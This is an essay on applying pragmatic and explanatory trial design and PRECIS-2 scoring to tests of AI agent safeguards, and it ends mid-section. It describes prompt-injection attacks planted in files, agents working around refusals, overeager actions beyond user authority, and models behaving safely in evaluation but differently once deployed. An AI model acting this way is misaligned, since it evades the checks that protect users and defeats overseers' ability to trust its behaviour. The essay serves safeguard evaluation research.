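# Pragmatic and explanatory trial design for testing AI agent safeguards

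## Explanatory and pragmatic trials, and how agent safeguards are tested

In medicine, an explanatory trial tests whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, while a pragmatic trial tests whether it does work when ordinary doctors give it to ordinary patients. The answers can differ, so the design has to suit whoever will act on the result.

Developers of AI agents have a similar problem. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or deleting files. Developers fit agents with safeguards, which are mechanisms meant to stop a harmful action before it takes effect. Researchers mostly test these safeguards in artificial settings. If a safeguard stops 90% of dangerous actions in a test, what must be true of the test for that figure to hold in live use?

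### Two attitudes to a trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides which participants get the treatment under study and which get a comparison, which may be another treatment, a placebo or usual care. Because the groups then differ at the start only by luck, researchers can attribute a later difference in outcomes to the treatment. Methodologists call this internal validity. Randomisation does not ensure applicability, or external validity, which is how directly someone can use the result in the setting where they have to make a decision. Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009) point out in *Making trials matter* that a trial can be free of bias and still have no relevance beyond the patients and clinics that took part.

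*Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (Schwartz and Lellouch, 1967) introduced the two terms with an imaginary cancer trial. A drug is supposed to make tumours more sensitive to radiation, and patients must take it for 30 days before radiotherapy, so the treatment group starts radiotherapy on day 31. The comparison group gets radiotherapy alone, and the trial's designers must decide when it should start.

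If the researchers want to know whether the drug sensitises tumours, the comparison group should also wait until day 31, so that the groups differ only in the drug. If they want to know which treatment to recommend, the comparison group should start treatment at once, because no doctor would make patients wait a month without giving them the drug. The delay then counts as a disadvantage of using the drug.

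Suppose that radiotherapy cures 55% of patients if it starts at once and 40% if it starts a month late, and that the drug followed by late radiotherapy cures 50%. The explanatory trial compares the drug with late radiotherapy alone and shows a gain of ten percentage points, so the drug works. The pragmatic trial compares it with immediate radiotherapy and shows a loss of five points, so nobody should prescribe it. Both results are correct. A positive result in the explanatory trial therefore leaves open whether to prescribe the drug, whereas a finding of no effect would have settled the question, since there would be no reason to accept the delay.

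Researchers often say that explanatory trials measure efficacy, the effect a treatment can have under ideal conditions, and that pragmatic trials measure effectiveness, the effect it has in normal practice. To measure efficacy, researchers tend to select patients who are likely to respond and to follow instructions, enforce the treatment strictly, and measure a surrogate outcome, such as a blood marker, as a convenient stand-in for what patients care about. To measure effectiveness, they enroll nearly everyone who would get the treatment anyway, let clinicians deliver it as they normally would, and count outcomes such as deaths or strokes. Most trials fall between these extremes.

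Participant selection alone can make a trial's results much less applicable. Treweek and Zwarenstein cite a survey that checked people with asthma in the community against the entry criteria of the 17 major trials behind an international asthma guideline. The median share who would have qualified for a trial was 4%. They also describe a trial of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) that excluded patients with recent cardiovascular events and followed the rest for eight months on average. Cardiovascular problems were still more common on rofecoxib, but people attributed this to a protective effect of the comparison drug. The manufacturer withdrew the drug only after a later trial with longer follow-up and some higher-risk patients.

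Schwartz and Lellouch thought that researchers who wanted to inform a practical decision still tended to design explanatory trials, "almost by default" as Loudon, Treweek and colleagues put it in *The PRECIS-2 tool* (2015). Loudon and colleagues built a scoring tool with nine domains so that trialists could catch this mismatch at the design stage. Researchers favour explanatory designs partly for statistical reasons, because uniform patients and strict delivery reduce noise and allow a smaller trial to detect an effect. Regulators also encourage these designs. Treweek and Zwarenstein quote guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that lists poor compliance and poorly trained observers, both common in ordinary care, as forms of "carelessness" that obscure differences between treatments. The one search for pragmatic trials that Treweek and Zwarenstein knew of found 95 published between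 1976 and 2002, against more than 168,000 randomised trials in PubMed for the same years. The search was narrow, so the true number is higher, but it is probably still a small share of the total.

Pragmatic trials have also drawn serious criticism. Singer and Vincent (2026), in *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, blame pragmatism for many of the inconclusive trials in their field. They cite three trials, with nearly 4,000 patients in total, that compared blood-pressure targets for patients in shock and had ordinary ward staff adjust the drugs. None of the trials came close to its targets, and only one kept the two groups' readings clearly apart. A null result from such a trial is hard to interpret, because the higher target may be useless or the patients may never have reached it. Kent and Kitsios (2009), in *Against pragmatism*, add that the average result of a broad trial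 can be as hard to apply to a particular patient as the result of a narrow one.

Treweek and Zwarenstein would start with a small explanatory trial when a treatment's mechanism is well understood. Researchers can stop if the treatment fails under ideal conditions, but if it succeeds, they still need a pragmatic trial to learn whether it works in practice. Most evidence on agent safeguards comes from the first, explanatory stage.

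### Agents and what restrains them

An agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a shell command or an email, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next action. A run can last for thousands of steps (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*). *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) explains that agents need different safeguards than chatbots do, because a filter can catch a harmful sentence after the model has written it but can't restore a deleted file or recall a sent email.

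Dangerous actions have several causes. An attacker may redirect the agent by planting instructions in a web page or email that it reads, which is called prompt injection. The agent may make a mistake, such as sending money to the wrong account. Or it may take an overeager action, which serves the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting old files to make room for new ones.

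A guardrail is a safeguard that automatically checks an agent's action and allows or blocks it. Some guardrails apply fixed rules, and others use a second model to judge the action. A second model that decides in place of the user is called a permission classifier. The guardrail in *StepGuard* (2026) inspects each proposed tool call, allows safe ones, and replaces unsafe ones with a message that prompts the agent to reconsider.

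At a confirmation step, the agent must get a person's approval before it acts. The message that the person sees is an approval prompt. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends approval gates for irreversible actions but notes that they raise costs and make the agent less responsive. Confirmation steps interrupt users, just as the drug in the radiotherapy example brings a delay, so a test in which nobody minds the interruptions leaves out part of what users will experience. In ordinary use, some users will respond to the interruptions by switching to bypass mode, a setting in which the agent runs without permission checks.

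### Four sources of evidence

The most common test is a fixed benchmark, a set of prepared tasks that researchers run in an isolated environment, or sandbox, usually with mock tools. In *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), for example, local stand-ins replace every outside service, including databases and deployment commands, and record what the agent tried to do. The agent can therefore attempt something destructive without causing harm. Many well-known benchmarks measure the agent rather than a safeguard. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for grading how readily an agent complies, and ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools' responses. To test a safeguard, researchers can run the same tasks with and without it.

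This is good explanatory practice, but the result can depend heavily on the set-up. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reports tests of a rule-based guardrail on tasks that include airline customers demanding refunds on non-refundable tickets. The guardrail rejects every call that breaks one of its rules, so by design no such violation can occur while it is running, and the researchers counted violations only in the runs without it. It remains uncertain whether the rules cover what goes wrong in a real airline's system.

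Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks of agent safety. Thirty-four used sandboxes, four used real tools inside isolated containers, one used a language model to imitate the tools, and one involved live systems. The more realistic benchmarks consistently reported higher rates of unsafe behaviour than less realistic ones covering similar risks. This suggests that tests with mock tools may understate unsafe behaviour, but the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of realism. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) considers the case of someone who infers from high task success with sandboxed tools that an agent will operate safely on real accounts. In that case, it rates the evidence that permission gates would contain the agent's authority over those accounts as absent.

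In adversarial testing, researchers attack the safeguard. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests guardrails for agents that control robots. The researchers install each guardrail in the same agent and send it unsafe instructions, which they generate with several categories of attack. They count the episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. They also run safe instructions to see how many tasks the agent still completes, and measure how much the guardrail slows it down. Such a test helps find weaknesses, but its overall score is harder to generalise because the researchers chose the mix of attacks, and real attackers may favour a different one.

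Neither method reveals much about how well a confirmation step works, because that depends on what a person does with the prompt. Testing one requires human participants, ideally assigned at random to different versions of the safeguard. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how such trials can go wrong. The developer may update the model partway through, or participants may ignore their instructions, and either can make the comparison between groups unreliable. Even a reliable result may not hold in ordinary use if the tasks were short and artificial or the participants knew more about AI than most users do.

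Finally, logs of real use record the actions an agent proposed, the prompts that appeared and the answers people gave. They capture ordinary users doing their own work, which no laboratory study quite reproduces. But they seldom contain a comparison group, and nobody has marked the dangerous actions in advance, so an analyst has to search for the ones that got through. Kirgis and colleagues, writing about logs of benchmark runs, advise that when an event is as rare as an agent deleting a database, analysts should design the search mainly to avoid missing cases, because they can check every hit by hand. This advice also applies to logs of real use.

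*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that controlled and live evaluations complement but cannot replace each other. That seems right, and it matches the sequence in medicine, where explanatory trials come first and pragmatic trials follow.

### Misses and false alarms

A safeguard can fail in two directions. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Here are invented results for a test with 1,000 actions:

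| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous actions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless actions | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%. The blocking rate (also called recall) is the remaining 90%. The false-alarm rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Each rate uses its own row's total as the denominator. Neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, because a safeguard that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Yet 24 of the 40 benchmarks in Li and colleagues' review measured only safety and did not check whether the agent could still do useful work.

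*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites an offline replay of recorded agent runs in which generic monitoring rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks from AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, but also flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs. A user who lost nearly a third of their ordinary sessions to false alarms would soon turn the monitor off.

A guardrail's score also depends on what the test counts as a failure. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) reports a guardrail that recovered 19.9% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Those failures include calling the wrong tool or not calling a required one, so the 19.9% is not comparable to a blocking rate for dangerous actions.

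Even if both rates carry over exactly, the safeguard can raise far more false alarms per catch in live use than in the test, because dangerous actions may be rarer. In the table, one action in ten was dangerous. Suppose that ordinary use has 10 dangerous actions for every 10,000 harmless ones. The safeguard still stops nine of the ten, but it also blocks 500 harmless actions, or about 56 false alarms for each catch. The test had one false alarm for every two catches. If the safeguard is a confirmation step and each block appears as an approval prompt, people will soon learn that the right answer is almost always yes.

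The false-alarm rate may not carry over to ordinary use either. *StepGuard* reviews all 575 of its guardrail's errors on fixed benchmarks, 307 false alarms and 268 misses. The largest group of false alarms, 43.6%, came from harmless uses of sensitive tools. A coding agent edits files and runs commands all day, so a guardrail with this weakness could have a noticeably higher false-alarm rate there than on a benchmark with fewer such actions.

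The 90% describes one set of dangerous actions and one way of running the safeguard. It will hold in live use only if the dangerous actions there resemble those in the test in kind and proportion. The safeguard also has to be running. If users spend a third of their sessions in bypass mode, and dangerous actions are spread evenly over sessions, the blocking rate falls from 90% to 60%. If the safeguard includes a confirmation step, users have to read the prompts about as carefully as the test participants did. The blocking rate is also a surrogate outcome, much like the blood marker in a drug trial, because even a correct block may not prevent the harm. An agent that cannot delete a file with one command may find another that does the same thing.

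## The nine PRECIS-2 domains applied to guardrails and confirmation steps

PRECIS-2 (Pragmatic Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary, second version) is a scoring tool by Loudon and colleagues that divides the question of how realistic a trial is into nine narrower ones, such as who takes part and what the researchers count. Most of these questions also apply to a test of a guardrail or a confirmation step, but some need new wording, and "participant" needs to be split into more than one term.

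### How the tool works

The team first decides whether the trial's purpose is explanatory or pragmatic. For each of nine design choices, called domains, it then imagines the most explanatory and the most pragmatic version before settling on its own. Next, it scores each choice from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic), with 3 for an equal mixture. If the team is unsure about a domain, it leaves the score blank and discusses the domain further. It marks the scores on a wheel with nine spokes, where more pragmatic choices sit farther from the hub. Finally, the team checks whether the scores fit the trial's purpose and changes the design if they don't.

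A score measures how closely the trial matches the conditions in which people will use its results, so scorers must first decide whose use they have in mind. A 5 is not a better mark than a 1. Loudon and colleagues give the example of a trial in a country's most specialised intensive care units. The setting is pragmatic if the results are meant for those units, but more explanatory if they are meant for all intensive care units. A bank that tests a guardrail on a copy of its own systems could give the setting a 4 or 5 for its own purposes, but a hospital reading the results should give it a lower score.

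In *Pragmatic Elements*, a chapter of a US National Institutes of Health textbook, O'Brien and Weinfurt also see nothing inherently better or worse about a pragmatic trial. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* similarly argues that researchers evaluating agents should choose an environment that suits their claim and describe that environment whenever they state the claim.

PRECIS-2 covers only applicability, and Loudon and colleagues tell readers to assess internal validity with other tools. Suppose a vendor offers a new confirmation step to all its customers and compares those who turn it on with those who don't. The comparison could score close to 5 on every domain because it reflects ordinary use. But cautious customers are more likely to turn the step on, and they would probably have had fewer accidents without it too.

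### How far to trust the scores

PRECIS-2 scores are of little use if careful readers disagree widely on them. Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues (2017), in *The PRECIS-2 tool has good interrater reliability and reasonable discriminant validity*, asked 19 experienced trialists to score 15 trial protocols independently. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when almost all the variation in scores comes from differences between the trials, and near 0 when it comes from the raters. The correlation was above 0.65 in seven of the nine domains. It was 0.60 for recruitment and 0.57 for flexibility of adherence, both with very wide confidence intervals (0.04 to 0.88 for adherence). Raters found these two domains hard to score because the protocols described them poorly. Only seven of the 19 raters scored all 15 protocols, and the main estimates use ten protocols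 and 12 raters.

The study also checked whether the scores could separate pragmatic trials from explanatory ones, using the judgement of two of the tool's authors as the standard. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, results ranged from 0.57 for organisation to 0.75 for primary outcome. With so few trials, the confidence interval for every domain included 0.5.

A more recent test found less agreement. In *Retrospective use of the Pragmatic-Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary-2 trial design tool*, Willis, Shiely and colleagues (2025) had two pairs of reviewers score 30 published trials. Within pairs, kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) never exceeded 0.33. The two pairs agreed no better with each other when each settled on a joint score. In eight domains, however, reviewers were within one point of each other more than 70% of the time. The choice of trials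 probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. The 2017 protocols were chosen to span the whole range, whereas most trials in the later study were pragmatic, so reviewers had fewer differences to detect.

Both studies used the tool on other people's finished designs, which is harder than using it on your own. The 2017 study cites a team of seven who scored their own trial with the original PRECIS. The average standard deviation of their scores fell from 1.16 to 0.61 after the team discussed them. I would not treat a one-point difference between two safeguard tests as meaningful. A written reason for each score is more useful than the score itself.

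Researchers can also call a trial pragmatic without scoring it. Dal-Ré, Janiaud and Ioannidis (2018), in *Real-world evidence*, found 615 trials with "pragmatic" or "naturalistic" in their titles. Of the 89 that tested medicines, 32 (36%) used a placebo, took place at a single centre or tested a medicine before it was licensed. Dal-Ré and colleagues think such trials depart too far from usual care to be called pragmatic, and want investigators to submit PRECIS-2 scores, with reasons, alongside their papers.

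Dal-Ré later proposed that a placebo, blinding or a single centre should be enough to classify a whole trial as explanatory. Zwarenstein, Thorpe and colleagues, four of the tool's developers, disagreed in *PRECIS-2 for retrospective assessment of RCTs in systematic reviews*. They know of no evidence on how much weight each feature should get, and would rather let readers compare individual domains with their own situation. A single-centre trial is still useful to whoever runs that centre. Rating each domain separately also suits agent safeguards, because a test can easily combine real tools with scripted attacks, and a single label would hide one or the other.

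### Users, agents and actions as participants

Searches of arXiv, PubMed and the web in early December 2026 found no published adaptation of PRECIS-2 to AI agents. The mapping below is therefore a proposal, and nobody has tested whether two people using it would give the same safeguard test similar scores.

The closest published work borrows methods other than PRECIS-2 from research on people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for trials that measure how access to AI affects people's performance. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for registering an experiment's plan before running it. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) treats agents as members of an epidemiological cohort. Jin, Noseworthy and Yao, in *Assessing Artificial Intelligence Solution Effectiveness*, discuss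 pragmatic trials of AI in health care, but in those trials the AI is the treatment. PRECIS-2 has already been used outside the clinic, and *PRECIS-2 used as an implementation science tool for global environmental health* applies it to a trial that aims to reduce the burning of household plastic in rural Guatemala.

In medicine, trial participants can be patients, the professionals who treat them, or both. *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent* (Norton, Loudon and colleagues, 2021) reworks all nine domains for trials that try to change what professionals do. *Integrating pragmatic and implementation science randomized clinical trial approaches* reports that raters can reliably use both versions of the tool together to score trials that target both groups.

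A participant in a safeguard test can be a user, an agent or a proposed action. A trial of approval prompts enrols users. A benchmark run of a guardrail often has no user, so it in effect enrols a set of proposed actions. The agent also matters, because a guardrail can work well with one model and badly with another. *RAIL Guard* (2026) ran 400 prepared scenarios with four models under four conditions, a total of 6,400 runs, and no guardrail strategy was best for every model.

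Users, agents and actions need separate scores wherever a domain concerns participants. Suppose a company recruits a broad range of ordinary users, gives them all the same new agent, and has them respond to scripted dangerous actions. Eligibility might score 5 for the users, 2 for the agents and 1 for the actions. The average of 2.7 would make the test look moderately realistic, but researchers would learn a lot from it about how people answer prompts and almost nothing about which prompts they will see.

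Actions are also grouped within sessions, and sessions within users, much as patients are grouped within clinics. Trialists already find this kind of nesting awkward. In *Comments, suggestions, and criticisms of the Pragmatic Explanatory Continuum Indicator Summary-2*, Willis, Shiely and colleagues reviewed 89 articles with substantive comments on the tool and reported concerns about scoring eligibility and recruitment in trials that randomise whole groups, such as clinics.

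The doctor's counterpart is the deployer, the person or company that installs the agent and configures its safeguards. On a home computer, the deployer and the user are usually the same person. In a company, an administrator may choose settings that the staff can't change.

### What the safeguard competes with

PRECIS-2 assumes that one group in the trial gets usual care. For agents, usual care is whatever people do now about dangerous actions. Some users approve commands by hand, some rely on a guardrail that came with the product, and some use bypass mode. A pragmatic comparison group keeps that mixture. A comparison with an agent that has no safeguard measures what a guardrail can do on its own, but it overstates the benefit to someone replacing a safeguard that already works fairly well.

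The nearest thing to a placebo is a guardrail that runs but never blocks anything. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* uses one in its unguarded runs, where the guardrail records the tool calls it would have rejected but lets them through. This shows how often the agent breaks the rules when nothing stops it, though few people would run an agent that way in practice.

Zwarenstein and colleagues accept that PRECIS-2 deals too briefly with the comparator and propose adding it as a tenth domain. If a trial has several groups, they would score each head-to-head comparison separately. *How Pragmatic Are Sarcopenia Intervention Studies?*, a review of 54 trials on age-related muscle loss, already scores the control group as a tenth domain. A new version of the tool is being developed, according to *Development, validation and dissemination of the PRECIS-3 tool*, a grant summary from Ireland's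 Health Research Board.

Norton and colleagues advise trial teams to describe usual practice at the start of a trial and track how it changes throughout. This is even more important for agents than for hospitals, because a vendor can change the default permission settings for every customer overnight.

### Who takes part, and where

*An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design* sorts the domains into three groups. The first contains eligibility, recruitment and setting, which determine who takes part and where.

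Eligibility concerns who gets into the trial. Loudon and colleagues give a 2 to a trial on Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that family doctors usually diagnose, because senior hospital specialists had to confirm each case. They give a 5 to a South African trial that accepted anyone over 15 with a rough clinical diagnosis of asthma. Leaving people out for known safety reasons generally doesn't lower the score, because those people wouldn't get the treatment in usual care either. A test of a coding agent's guardrail can likewise leave out hospital equipment if nobody intends to connect the agent to any.

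*AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) gives an example of explanatory eligibility applied to actions. The researchers placed a guardrail just before the agent's final reply to the user, where it can't undo anything the agent has already done. They therefore kept only cases in which the reply itself causes the harm, for example by leaking hidden instructions. Many attacks in one of their benchmarks do their damage earlier, so they kept just 35 cases from it. This is a reasonable way to test whether the guardrail can judge a reply, but a user who installs it will also face the attacks the researchers left out.

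The choice of actions can change the conclusion. Li and colleagues compared how twelve models ranked on four safety benchmarks. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model that ranked as safe on one benchmark did not reliably rank as safe on another. They also found that existing benchmarks concentrate on outside risks, such as attacks, and neglect risks that come from the agent itself. A guardrail could do well on such benchmarks and still miss most overeager actions.

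Recruitment concerns how participants reach the trial, and any extra effort to find them lowers the score. Loudon and colleagues gave a 2 to an asthma trial that first recruited by postal questionnaire, which probably attracted healthier and more motivated patients. When too few people replied, the researchers also enrolled patients who came to the clinic, and the score rose to 3. For users, the pragmatic approach is to put the safeguard in the product they already use. Paid volunteers who know they are in a study of dangerous commands will probably read the prompts more carefully than they would at work. For agents, recruitment adds little to eligibility, so it seems best to leave the score blank.

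Recruitment of actions means where the researchers got them. Researchers can take consecutive actions from ordinary sessions, write their own, or have a model generate them. An invented set can be unrepresentative even if it has the right mix of dangers, because invented examples tend to be tidier than real ones.

PRECIS-2 was not built for attackers, who can read about a guardrail and try something else the same week. A patient's disease doesn't usually change in response to a trial report. A sample of last month's real attacks might deserve a 5 for a decision about next month, but that score would soon be out of date.

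Setting is the easiest domain to translate, since mock tools in a sandbox are clearly at the explanatory end and people's own files and accounts are at the pragmatic end. Loudon and colleagues score a trial at one specialised army medical centre 2 and a trial spread over 25 ordinary British practices 5. A test in one company's code repository, even with real tools, resembles the army trial if other companies are meant to use the result.

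Researchers have good reasons for choosing artificial settings. *DynSTEER* (2026), which evaluates agents while they work, uses local environments because outside services go down, change their formats and limit requests. WebArena, a collection of self-hosted websites, falls between artificial and live settings, and *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* describes it as both realistic and reproducible.

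*AI Sandboxes* calls for researchers to run the same comparison in the sandbox and in deployment, and to check whether success rates, safety events and the effects of attacks correspond. Without such a comparison, nobody knows how much a low score for setting matters. One risk Li and colleagues list is that a model behaves safely during evaluation but pursues other goals once deployed. If an agent can tell that its tools are fake, a sandbox may reveal little about what it would do with real ones.

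### Running the safeguard

Organisation covers the staff, skills and equipment used to deliver the treatment. Loudon and colleagues score a research network for acute lung failure at 1 because it relied on ten academic centres with extra staff and equipment. Ordinary hospitals then had trouble adopting a treatment that had worked in the network. A safeguard test gets a similar score if security engineers tune the guardrail for weeks, or if the permission classifier runs on a larger model than the product's budget allows.

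Extra resources don't count against the score if they are essential and the researchers make them part of the intervention. A vendor who tests a permission classifier with an expensive model can likewise make that model part of the intervention, provided that customers get it too.

PRECIS-2 has two domains for flexibility, one for the people who deliver the treatment and one for the people who receive it. The first covers how much freedom clinicians have in delivering the treatment. A trial of a drug infusion during caesarean sections that gave detailed instructions and recorded every violation scores 2. A trial of therapy for depression that left timing and additional treatments to the therapists scores 5.

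For a safeguard, delivery concerns the deployer's choices about which tools the guardrail covers, how sensitive it is, which commands it always allows, and which actions trigger an approval prompt. In an explanatory test, the researchers fix all of these settings, whereas in a pragmatic one, deployers get the usual documentation and choose the settings themselves, including badly chosen exceptions. Deployers may also keep other protections, such as backups, which can make the safeguard look less valuable because some of the harm would have been reversible anyway.

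Model updates create a trade-off between internal and external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends pinning the model version to protect internal validity, but in ordinary use vendors update models often. A pragmatic trial could allow updates if both groups get each one at the same time. The result would then be an average over several versions, which is harder to explain but closer to what customers will experience.

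Adherence concerns the people who receive the intervention. A drug trial becomes more explanatory if it withdraws patients who take less than 90% of their tablets, while ordinary encouragement from a doctor doesn't lower the score. Users of a confirmation step can read each prompt, approve without reading, or switch to bypass mode. A laboratory study that makes everyone read the prompt for ten seconds measures what the step could achieve if people paid attention. If the intervention is designed to make people pay attention, such as by having them type the name of the file they are about to delete, the score needs a note. Zwarenstein and colleagues would leave the domain blank in that case.

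The agent also has to adhere, by respecting a refusal rather than working around it. Many test designs could hide a workaround by ending the run at the first block, which amounts to assuming perfect adherence. A pragmatic design lets the run continue and keeps any instruction to respect refusals that the product normally includes.

PRECIS-2 leaves the adherence domain blank for surgery, since a patient under anaesthetic can't fail to comply. Similarly, if employees can neither see nor disable a company guardrail, the adherence score for users should be left blank, though the agent still needs a score.

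### What the researchers measure

The follow-up domain covers how closely researchers observe participants compared with usual care. Loudon and colleagues give a 1 to a surgical trial that put patients on a heart monitor for 72 hours and took extra blood tests. They give a 4 to a trial of a pain course with postal questionnaires after six and twelve months. Observation may change behaviour, because someone who knows that a researcher is recording the screen will think harder about an approval prompt. Even very detailed silent logging is much less of a problem if the product already does it and nobody acts on the logs during the trial.

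Explanatory trials often follow people only during treatment, while pragmatic trials may follow them well beyond it. Duration matters in safeguard trials because an hour in a laboratory is too short for users to grow tired of approval prompts, and a user may need weeks to notice that the agent deleted the wrong folder.

The primary outcome is the main result measured in a trial, and it should matter to the participants. In a trial of fall prevention among elderly people, falls would score high and bone density, a surrogate, would score low. An agent's user cares about lost work, leaked data, money sent to the wrong place and the time the safeguard takes. Blocking rates are less directly relevant to these concerns. The score also falls if specialists have to judge the outcome, as when three experts graded photographs of faces in the Bell's palsy trial. Having a panel of researchers or a second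 model decide which actions were "unsafe" would lower the score in a similar way.

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on whether attempted or completed violations are counted. Under one kind of pressure, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden actions at a rate of 82% but completed them at a rate of 41%, because the environment stopped the other half. The paper argues for counting attempts as well, since a check that works in one place may fail in another. Attempts are the better measure of the agent's tendencies, but a user deciding whether to install a safeguard would care more about completed violations, and most about the damage they did.

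The last domain, primary analysis, covers whether the researchers include all the data. The pragmatic choice is usually an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as assigned and so includes people who ignored or switched off the safeguard. Dropping everyone who used bypass mode would show only how well the safeguard works for people who keep it on, and those people are probably more careful in other ways too.

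According to Loudon and colleagues, missing data makes a result less certain without making the trial more explanatory. *DynSTEER*, for example, drew 100 software tasks from a benchmark but had to remove any whose software environment failed to load, which left 39. But if the guardrail itself crashes, the run should stay in the analysis, because the guardrail would crash in ordinary use too.

Intention-to-treat analysis can also make relaxing a safeguard look harmless when it isn't. Suppose a vendor hopes to show that a permission classifier is no more dangerous than asking the user every time. If many people in both groups switch to bypass mode, the groups will have similar accident rates even if the classifier is more dangerous. Loudon and colleagues note that intention-to-treat analysis is usually unsuitable for trials meant to show that one option is no worse than another. The vendor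 should also report results for the people who kept their assigned safeguard on.

### The mapping in one table

The questions about medicine paraphrase Loudon and colleagues. The last row is the domain that Zwarenstein and colleagues propose to add.

| Domain | Question in medicine | Counterpart for a safeguard | What a 1 looks like | What a 5 looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | How similar are participants to people who would get the treatment in usual care? | How similar are the users, agents and actions to those in ordinary use? | Expert testers, one agent, only attacks that the safeguard should catch | Anyone who would run the agent, in the versions they run, with dangerous and harmless actions in their usual proportions |
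| Recruitment | How much extra effort goes into finding participants? | How do users join, and where do the actions come from? | Paid volunteers and actions that researchers wrote | Users who meet the safeguard in the product, and actions from their own work |
| Setting | How different is the place from usual care? | How different are the tools, data and accounts? | Mock tools in a sandbox | Users' own machines, files and accounts |
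| Organisation | What extra staff, skills and resources does the trial provide? | What extra engineers, training and computing power does it provide? | Specialists tune the guardrail, which runs on a larger model than the product will | Only the staff and computing power that deployers already have |
| Flexibility of delivery | How freely can clinicians vary the treatment? | How freely can deployers configure the safeguard? | One fixed configuration, with no other protections | Deployers choose settings, exceptions and other protections as usual |
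| Flexibility of adherence | What does the trial do to make participants comply? | Can users ignore the safeguard or switch it off, and can the agent try again after a refusal? | Users must read every prompt, and the run ends at the first refusal | Users may skim prompts or use bypass mode, and the agent carries on |
| Follow-up | How closely do researchers observe participants? | How closely, and for how long, do they observe users and agents? | One hour of screen recording, with questions after each prompt | Routine product logs over several months |
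| Primary outcome | Does the outcome matter to patients? | Does the outcome matter to users? | Blocking rate, as judged by a second model | Lost files, leaked data or misdirected payments |
| Primary analysis | Does the analysis include all the data? | Does it include every user, session and action? | Only sessions in which the safeguard ran and users followed instructions | Everyone as assigned, including people in bypass mode |
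| Comparator (proposed) | Does the comparison group get usual care? | Does the comparison group do what people do now? | No safeguard, or one that never blocks | The current mixture of prompts, guardrails and bypass mode |

### Scoring an invented test

A company sells a coding agent and wants to know whether a new permission classifier is ready for its customers, most of whom approve commands by hand. Its researchers write 500 attacks. Each plants an instruction in a file and leads the agent to propose one dangerous action, which the agent would carry out with mock tools. The classifier runs with the settings and hardware planned for release, and an engineer restarts it when it fails. The classifier times out before reaching a verdict in 50 runs, which the researchers discard. It blocks 405 of the remaining 450 actions, so the company reports a blocking rate of 90%.

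Here are the scores, with the company's customers as the intended users:

| Domain | Score | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| Eligibility: actions | 1 | Every action is an attack, with no harmless or overeager actions |
| Eligibility: agents | 4 | Customers run this agent, though some have older versions |
| Eligibility: users | blank | No users take part |
| Recruitment: actions | 1 | The researchers wrote all 500 attacks |
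| Setting | 1 | All the tools are mock tools |
| Organisation | 4 | The hardware matches the product, but customers won't have an engineer standing by |
| Flexibility of delivery | 2 | The settings are the planned defaults, but nobody can change them or add exceptions |
| Flexibility of adherence: agents | 1 | Each run ends as soon as the classifier blocks an action |
| Flexibility of adherence: users | blank | No users take part |
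| Follow-up | 1 | Researchers record every step, and nothing after the verdict |
| Primary outcome | 1 | A blocking rate stands in for harm |
| Primary analysis | 1 | The 50 runs without a verdict are missing |
| Comparator (proposed) | 1 | The only comparison is with an agent that has no safeguard |

This is a sensible design for testing whether the classifier can recognise attacks. If it had blocked only 40% of them, the company could have gone back to work on it without disrupting any customers. But the same scores make the 90% a poor basis for releasing the classifier. They don't show how far the live block rate would be from 90%, or even whether it would be lower, since real attacks might be cruder than the researchers' and easier to catch.

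Some of the problems are easy to fix. The company already has the data to calculate the blocking rate based on how the product handles timeouts. If the product allows an action whenever the classifier times out, the rate is 405 out of 500, or 81%. If it blocks the action, the rate is 455 out of 500, or 91%, but harmless actions will also fail whenever the classifier is slow. The company can also let the agent continue after each block and count how often it gets the same result another way. To measure false alarms, it can add harmless actions from its logs to the test, with customers' permission.

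The blanks are harder to fill. Customers who now approve commands by hand may check the agent's work less once a classifier approves them instead, and scripted attacks can't show whether this happens, however many are run.

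## The surgical safety checklist in pilot hospitals and in routine use

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the Surgical Safety Checklist, a list of safety steps for operating room teams to confirm. Researchers first studied it in eight pilot hospitals, where the death rate fell by almost half after teams began to use it. When 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, adopted surgical checklists under government pressure, the death rate barely changed, and researchers disagree about why.

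### What the team confirms

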